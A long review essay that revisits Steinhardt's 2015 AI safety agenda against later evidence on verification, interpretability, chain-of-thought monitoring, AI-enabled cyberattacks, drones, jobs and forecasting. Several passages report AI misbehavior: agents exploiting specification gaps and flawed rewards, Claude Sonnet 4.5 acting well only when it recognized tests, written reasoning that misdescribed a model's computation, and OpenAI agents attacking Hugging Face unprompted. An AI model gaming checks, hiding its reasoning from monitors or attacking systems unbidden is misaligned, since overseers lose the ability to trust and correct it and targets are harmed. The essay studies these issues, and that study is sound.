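AI is also improving the tools that verify neural networks. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning that its developers described what they wanted and an AI wrote the code. It solved 3,108 problems, compared with the winner's 3,164, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. nnenum, an older tool by one of Vibecheck's developers, came eleventh. However, better tools don't remove the explosion in the number of cases, so easier proofs will probably help ordinary software more than large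 networks.

Mathematics is an especially favorable case because its specifications are already easy to write. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem states long before anyone proves it, and the statement can be far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its first proof filled more than 100 pages. Software is harder to specify. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts customer records, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every record meets this specification, because an empty list is in order, and Lean would accept the proof because it is correct. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same records as the input. An agent that looks for the easiest way to pass a check may well find such a gap, as agents do with flawed rewards. Errors in specifications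 therefore become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce, especially if people stop reading the programs.

Language models have made specification somewhat easier. They can turn an English requirement into a formal one and suggest conditions that the user forgot, such as keeping all the records. The user still has to judge whether the result expresses what they want, because no theorem prover can check that.

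The formal languages have improved too. The competition's old language for stating properties could not express sines and cosines, so the designers of the power-grid problems had to build those functions into the network. A new version released in 2026 allows such calculations, as well as properties that involve several networks, though it still describes relations between numbers. Within a year, every set of problems in the main track used it, which supports Steinhardt's guess that researchers would respond to better tools.

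A developer could now use a language model to classify the speech transcriber's output as acceptable or not, which was impossible in 2015. The specification would then contain a neural network far too large for any existing verifier. Even if someone managed the proof, it would show only that the language model classifies the transcriber's output as acceptable, even where the language model is wrong.

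## Understanding how a model reaches its decisions

A proof protects only against failures that somebody thought to rule out. If engineers could follow how a system reaches its decisions, they might also notice failures that nobody had foreseen. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt lists opacity as one of four engineering defects and one of five routes to catastrophe, and he includes transparency among his research directions.

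In 2015 engineers usually explained a model's mistakes through error analysis, looking for the inputs that had most influenced each wrong prediction. Steinhardt thought they could not keep relying on this method, because it took a lot of work even for narrow systems. He also saw a larger danger, that people could lose control of institutions they had handed to opaque systems. His example was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

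### Would transparency be enough?

Steinhardt writes that, to the extent that people can see how an AI makes decisions, "it should be relatively easy to ensure that its impact will be positive".

Steinhardt's own example, the 2010 flash crash, fits this claim poorly, because the market could have surprised traders even if each had understood their own program. In a joint report that September, two US regulators traced the crash partly to one fund's program, which sold futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Anyone at the fund could have understood that rule. But other automated traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

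Transparency also helps only if people recognize bad decisions, and Steinhardt argues that people are often mistaken about what they value. Suppose a bank can see that its loan program rejects people who have recently moved. The bank still has to decide whether that is fair, and it may want to keep the rule because it is profitable. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that transparency helps people find faults they would want to fix.

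### Convincing a blind judge

Researchers need a definition of an understandable system to test even the weaker claim. Steinhardt cites one from Christiano's *Advisor games*. Under this definition, a vision program, for example, is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

In the general version, a person must make a decision that is too hard to make alone, such as a medical diagnosis. Two AI advisors each recommend an answer. A friendly one tries to help the person choose well and a hostile one tries to make them choose badly, but the person doesn't know which is which. The person can question both, ask for the past cases behind each diagnosis, and hear the advisors criticize each other. The task has an understandable solution if there is a friendly advisor and a way for the person to judge the advice that together lead to good decisions, whatever the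 hostile advisor does.

Christiano found a "glaring flaw" in this. The friendly advisor can follow an algorithm with a good record. The judge then only has to find out which advisor really followed it, and can do so with the halving method used in debate. Suppose the algorithm diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays and has learned that those taken with a portable scanner usually come from very sick patients. The judge can confirm every step of the arithmetic and never learn that the diagnosis depends on the scanner. The judge no longer has to trust the advisor but still has to trust the algorithm, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

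He considered several fixes, such as hiding the algorithm's record from the judge or asking researchers to "be a good sport" and reject such solutions on sight, but none satisfied him. He added that if advisor games remained out of reach as machine learning advanced, this would be a weak warning sign that AI would be hard to control.

### One circuit in GPT-2

Most transparency researchers examined a model's computation directly instead of relying on its explanations of its own decisions. The 2016 list did not include transparency among its five problems, even though Olah co-wrote the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave transparency no heading of its own in 2021. It still became one of the largest programs in AI safety, under the name mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google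 DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and several other institutions.

Steinhardt contributed to one of the best-known results in interpretability. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right last word is "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

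GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score. The right name scored on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e^3.56).

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, say Anna, Tom and Lucy. They then ran the original again, but replaced one head's contribution with the one it had made for the copy. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head had been carrying information the model needed. Starting from the output and working backward, they reconstructed the main steps:

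1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first one and register that the name is a repeat.
2. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads look back over the names, now mostly at "Mary", and copy what they find to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Oddly, one class makes the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

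As a test, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages. The remaining heads still produced 87% of the original gap, but the explanation is less complete than that figure suggests. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers in the full model, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. If a model contains two copies of the same circuit, an explanation that mentions only one can easily pass the first test.

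They therefore added a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap, so the explanation had missed something the model was doing.

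The explanation was still good enough to predict a failure. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. But it is a small example of what Steinhardt found missing in 2015, a way to predict when a model will fail in a new situation. Researchers still test methods on the same task, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does.

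### From heads to features

Whole heads are rather coarse parts, and single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to do several unrelated jobs. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training a second network to imitate the neurons using millions of new units, called features. Training minimizes

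‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features),

summed over the layers, where y is the output of the original neurons and ŷ is the imitation. A larger λ gives a simpler imitation with bigger errors. Only about a hundred features are active at each word, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, in which arrows show how strongly each feature affects later ones. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. If "say Austin" receives 6 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 from everything else, its total input is 10, most of it from "Texas".

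*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a second path that skipped Texas. To check the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". In another case, features for "rabbit" became active before the model began a line of verse that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

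How much of a model's behavior such methods explain depends on the measure:

| Method | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 circuit | Score gap that remains without the other heads | 87% |
| Features in place of neurons, in a small research model | Same next word as the original | 50% |
| Simplified attribution graph | Share of the full graph's explanation that it keeps | about 80% |
| Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts that gave "satisfying insight" | about 25% |

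The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues left out words that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. The 25% figure is the researchers' own estimate. Even a simplified graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows.

The graphs also show what information moved between words, but not why the model attended to particular words. An attribution graph would therefore miss the crucial step in the GPT-2 circuit, which is turning attention away from "John". By contrast, Wang and colleagues explained the attention heads but did not study the neurons.

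These gaps matter for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit using their method would probably miss dangerous reasoning, so finding none would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Other groups have still taken up the approach. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

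### Is full understanding a realistic goal?

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now wants to judge methods by whether they help with a specific safety task.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, another way of extracting features. It had expected classifiers built on readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features never reproduced a model's activity accurately enough, and the errors showed no sign of going away. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 made experiments hard to interpret. The team did find the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

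Its main example is also a good test of Steinhardt's claim about transparency. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers used two contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being under test. They then subtracted this direction from the activity, replacing h with h − αv, where h is the activity, v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. The rate rose to about 8%.

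Looking inside the model had thus revealed a fault that was not apparent from its behavior, even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside it. This supports the weaker version of Steinhardt's claim. But finding the fault didn't fix it, and altering a model's activity can cause odd behavior, so 8% may not be the model's true rate. The result was also embarrassing for the more ambitious researchers, because sparse autoencoders, after years of work, did no better than a direction derived from one pair of prompts.

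*An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. Developers who don't know why a fix works cannot tell when it will stop working. The post cites progress in new models trained to have sparse connections, where about six attention channels and neurons explain behavior roughly as complex as GPT-2's name task. The GPT-2 circuit used 1,664 channels (26 heads with 64 each) and did not explain the neurons. But the new models were built to be readable, so the comparison is weak evidence of how readable ordinary models are. According to the post, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

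A commenter replied that nobody could hold all the details of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. In the commenter's view, researchers who settle for less certainty are already pragmatists. This is a strong argument against making complete understanding the goal, though not against making explanations more rigorous.

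Christopher Potts of Stanford is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers do have that advantage. Wang and colleagues could replay the same sentence as often as they liked with one head changed, which no biologist can do with an animal. But people wrote only the training program, not the resulting network, and companies replace their models every few months.

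*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that under the pragmatic approach, methods that look inside a model now have to compete with easier methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores best on the chosen measure, whether or not it improves understanding. Many researchers work on interpretability, and developers use some of their results, but researchers still disagree about how to measure success.

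### Reasoning in plain sight

Steinhardt expected transparency to be especially hard to achieve in AIs that reach decisions through long series of steps. Today's reasoning models work this way, but they write out many of the steps in ordinary language before answering. Developers encouraged this "chain of thought" because it improves the answers, and transparency was a side effect. A person or another model can read the text for signs of planned misbehavior. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in such monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehavior and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it through other choices in building models.

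A model's written reasoning may also misdescribe its computation. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a target answer, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. Interpretability can therefore help check written reasoning, at least in cases small enough to trace.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining. The second is controlling what the written reasoning looks like, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. Both are imperfect indicators, but they suggest that more intelligent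 models will be harder to monitor this way. In tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Who gets to look

A company's ability to read its own model's reasoning does not make the model transparent to anyone else. This was part of Steinhardt's worry about institutions. The legal scholar Christoph Winter shares it, arguing in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

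Steinhardt later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Transluce would be one of its four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. The arrangement gives outsiders a closer look than they could get from a finished product. Each assessor agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

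### Changing anything changes everything

Steinhardt's complaint that models are monolithic has received far less attention than the problem of opacity. He took it from D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, whose 2014 paper *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* contains the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Steinhardt thought that a chain of small models could be even harder to manage than one large model. Suppose one model predicts how long a delivery will take, and its estimates are always 10 minutes too short. A second model uses those estimates to calculate the arrival times given to customers, and it has learned to add 10 minutes. If an engineer then corrects the first model, the second will still add 10 minutes, and every customer will get the wrong time. Ordinary software prevents this with contracts between components, but a learned model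 adapts to whatever it receives, including mistakes.

Developers have since largely moved to single large models. This removes many connections that could break, but leaves engineers with no separate part to repair. When Claude Mythos Preview developed unwanted behaviors in training, Anthropic went back to an earlier version instead of removing them. Businesses that build on a model face Sculley's problem again with each new version, because they tailored their instructions to the old one's quirks.

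Interpretability researchers have found some natural modules. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, separate circuits work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. For 36 + 59, one would supply the final 5 and the other a total in the nineties. But Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt, some cooperating and some competing. GPT-2 also has backup heads that take over when other heads are removed, so an engineer can remove an important part and see almost no change. The engineer therefore can't tell what a part does by taking it out.

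Sparse models come closest to an answer, because a part with few connections can directly affect only a few others. Another proposal, gradient routing, confines what a model learns about a chosen behavior to a chosen part of the network. But being able to read a part doesn't mean engineers can replace it. To meet Steinhardt's complaint, they would have to retrain one part and show that the rest still worked as before. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* acknowledges that its sparse models cannot themselves scale up to the most capable systems, and aims first for a readable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. The DeepMind team sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become efficient enough to use as frontier models.

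## Forecasts of cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons and unemployment

A model could do great harm even if engineers understood it completely. A criminal could use it to break into a hospital's computers, or it could work so well that millions of people lost their jobs. Steinhardt's fifth research direction in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, strategic assessment and planning, covers such dangers. He asked researchers to study specific risks, forecast their effects and work out useful policies, partly with economists and security experts. Amodei and colleagues left this direction out of their five problems because their list covered only accidents.

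Steinhardt thought catastrophes from cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons and unemployment were each unlikely, so their absence doesn't refute him. But he also described who would cause the harm, by what means and how quickly, and much of that can be compared with what has happened since.

### Attackers with AI

Steinhardt expected that as cars and other devices went online, a small group with AI tools could take them over and use them as weapons. People soon took over such devices without AI. In July 2015, a month after the essay appeared, two security researchers showed they could take control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2016, a network of hijacked cameras and home routers, running software that three young Americans had written, made several major websites unreachable for hours.

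AI became a serious tool for attackers in 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In November it described a campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though few of the attempted break-ins succeeded and it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, discussed such attacks mostly as a hypothetical danger in 2025 and described real incidents in 2026, according to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*.

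The extortion case fits Steinhardt's forecast well, because one person did work that would normally take a team. Nothing so far has come close to harming a large fraction of humanity, which was his threshold. He also assumed that a person would direct each attack, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

It is harder to say how much the newest models add. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence and separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

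Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organizations that searched their own software, so they may have found more because they looked harder. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

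These results are more worrying than they may sound. If earlier models could already find many flaws, the main obstacle for attackers was probably writing exploits, and that is where the models improved sharply. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Does AI need a raw material?

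Steinhardt argued that governments would find AI much harder to control than nuclear fission or synthetic biology because it "does not rely on any specific raw materials". The US government has treated advanced chips much like such a material, restricting their export to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*).

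Chips matter for building the best models. According to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips.

A finished model, however, is a file that anyone can copy once its developer publishes the weights, and no government can recall the copies. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small downloadable models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but an attacker with a cheap model can run many copies at once.

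Steinhardt was therefore wrong about training models but right about copying them, which matters more for his scenario because a small group of attackers was never likely to train a leading model itself. Chip controls can still delay the release of downloadable models with dangerous abilities. If downloadable models lag eight months behind the best private ones, defenders have that long to use the private ones on their own software.

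He also suggested that a small team could get more computing power by hijacking other people's computers, and noted that the largest such network had spanned 30 million machines. The attackers of 2025 used a commercial model, which was easier. Companies can monitor the use of their commercial models and close accounts that misuse them, a form of control that the essay doesn't consider. Anthropic discovered both of the 2025 campaigns through such monitoring, but no company monitors an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

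### Cheap drones, slow rules

Steinhardt predicted that weaponized drones would be cheap, hard to stop and autonomous. He was right that they would be cheap. The Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some thousands of kilometers from the front, and destroyed bombers that had cost vastly more. These cases match his expectation that both terrorists and governments would use such weapons.

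Autonomy has come more slowly, and people have piloted most of the drones in these wars. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used drones programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone on their own. Jamming, the usual defense against piloted drones, cuts the link to the pilot, so both sides in Ukraine have added software that keeps a drone on its target after the link is lost.

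On 21 November 2026, after governments had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Steinhardt feared that technology would move faster than policy on unemployment, but so far this has been more true of weapons.

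### Fewer first jobs

Steinhardt wrote in 2015 that automation was already reducing the number of available jobs. The US labor market over the next few years gives little support to this claim, since unemployment fell from 5.3% in June 2015 to 3.5% in late 2019. He also forecast that AI might automate many jobs quickly and cause unemployment to spike before governments could respond.

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a large US payroll company. Using these records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide job loss associated with AI, but they did find a gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, this group's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones.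 Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

It is less certain that AI caused this. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps. In criticizing an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) accepted that young workers were in difficulty but considered the study's explanation flawed.

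In France, too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the country's central bank published in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

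Canadian studies have found a smaller role for AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from the national statistics agency, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Researchers at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, while workers already in those jobs have left or lost them at about the same rate as other workers. They measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

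If AI is causing part of this, it is doing so mainly by reducing hiring. A company that stops hiring shrinks only as fast as its staff leave. If a tenth leave each year and nobody replaces them, the workforce is about a third smaller after four years. That is slow enough for governments to respond, unlike the spike Steinhardt feared, but it is also easy to overlook because the people it harms were never hired.

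The evidence does not yet refute his forecast. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot determine AI's total effect, partly because firms' use of it remains modest. The small effects found so far may therefore be due more to companies' limited use of AI than to limits in its abilities. The American data also end in June 2026, before much stronger models came out that autumn.

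### Predicting test scores

Steinhardt took up forecasting in August 2021, when his group at Berkeley paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was MATH, which his group had helped create from mathematics competition problems. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and someone had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

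The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the figure for 2025 surprisingly high. But a model called Minerva reached 50.3% three years early, in a result its makers published on the day of the 2022 deadline. If they had published it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked far better, so a single result is weak evidence for judging forecasters. Even then, progress would have been faster than forecast.

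The table compares the contest's first round with a survey of 421 people about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the survey.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2022** | | |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
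| Classifying photographs altered by an attacker | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| **End of 2025** | | |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

In 2022, robustness to attack was the only score below the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was advancing slowly while capabilities advanced quickly. He had done worse than the forecasters himself, and he thought most machine-learning researchers would have too.

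He then published his own forecasts for 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile, so both were well within the range he expected. He concluded that experts predict AI progress quite well when they have to commit to numbers, but much less well in hallway conversations. Superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on other subjects, expected too little progress. He acknowledged that two questions were limited evidence.

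A larger study supports Steinhardt on the superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave a 21.4% chance to the result later achieved on the MATH benchmark, and the superforecasters 9.3%. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. An AI did so in July 2025. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend.

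The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks. This seriously limits how useful forecasting can be for Steinhardt's purposes, because policymakers can't choose between a 1% and a 20% estimate of the chance of disaster by checking who predicted the test scores accurately.

Predictions of test scores have improved since 2022, as the table shows, but Steinhardt had asked in his essay for forecasts of AI's effects on the world. The same 421 people underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. They were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly, so their error on revenue wasn't due to skepticism.

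AI may eventually do this forecasting. In 2022, when Steinhardt's group released a collection of questions for training AI forecasters, the programs were much worse than people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Dominus (2026) objects in *The copier line* that on questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters receive the market's price, and no human or AI on the leaderboard clearly does better than copying it.

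### Testing for danger

Much of strategic assessment is now measuring what a model can do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, ideally before release. Under its 2023 framework, for example, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking abilities since the same year.

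Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated network with several computers and weaknesses. The testers put an agent on the network and give it a goal, such as taking over the whole system. The agent has to find a way in, move from machine to machine and complete every step of the attack unaided. The score is the average number of steps it completes. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview improved significantly on earlier models in these simulations. It completed one range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed that range before.

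Such tests avoid the main weakness of forecasts, because nobody has to guess what a future model will do, but they give little warning. Their results also apply only to the version tested. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which led some people to dismiss the later, much stronger version as hype. Good tests quickly become too easy. In June 2026, the best models had nearly mastered every public test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of. Results are less reliable when models recognize a test and behave differently.

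Developers also choose what to measure. The survey about 2025 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question went unanswered.

Even so, the study of AI and cyber-attacks has become a research program, with government institutes and companies devoted to it, shared tests, and results that affect decisions, including Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected organizations at first. Research on jobs is nearly as developed. Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford now updates its main figures every month to detect changes early, though it is less clear that governments act on the figures. Autonomous weapons have no public equivalent, because armies seldom publish how well their systems work.

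Steinhardt also wanted researchers to look for risks that everyone had missed, and his own list had a large gap. He mentioned synthetic biology only as an example of a technology that is easier to control than AI, and didn't consider that AI might help people misuse it. The forecasters in the survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many of them had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, but a model also qualifies for the rating if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have reached that level.
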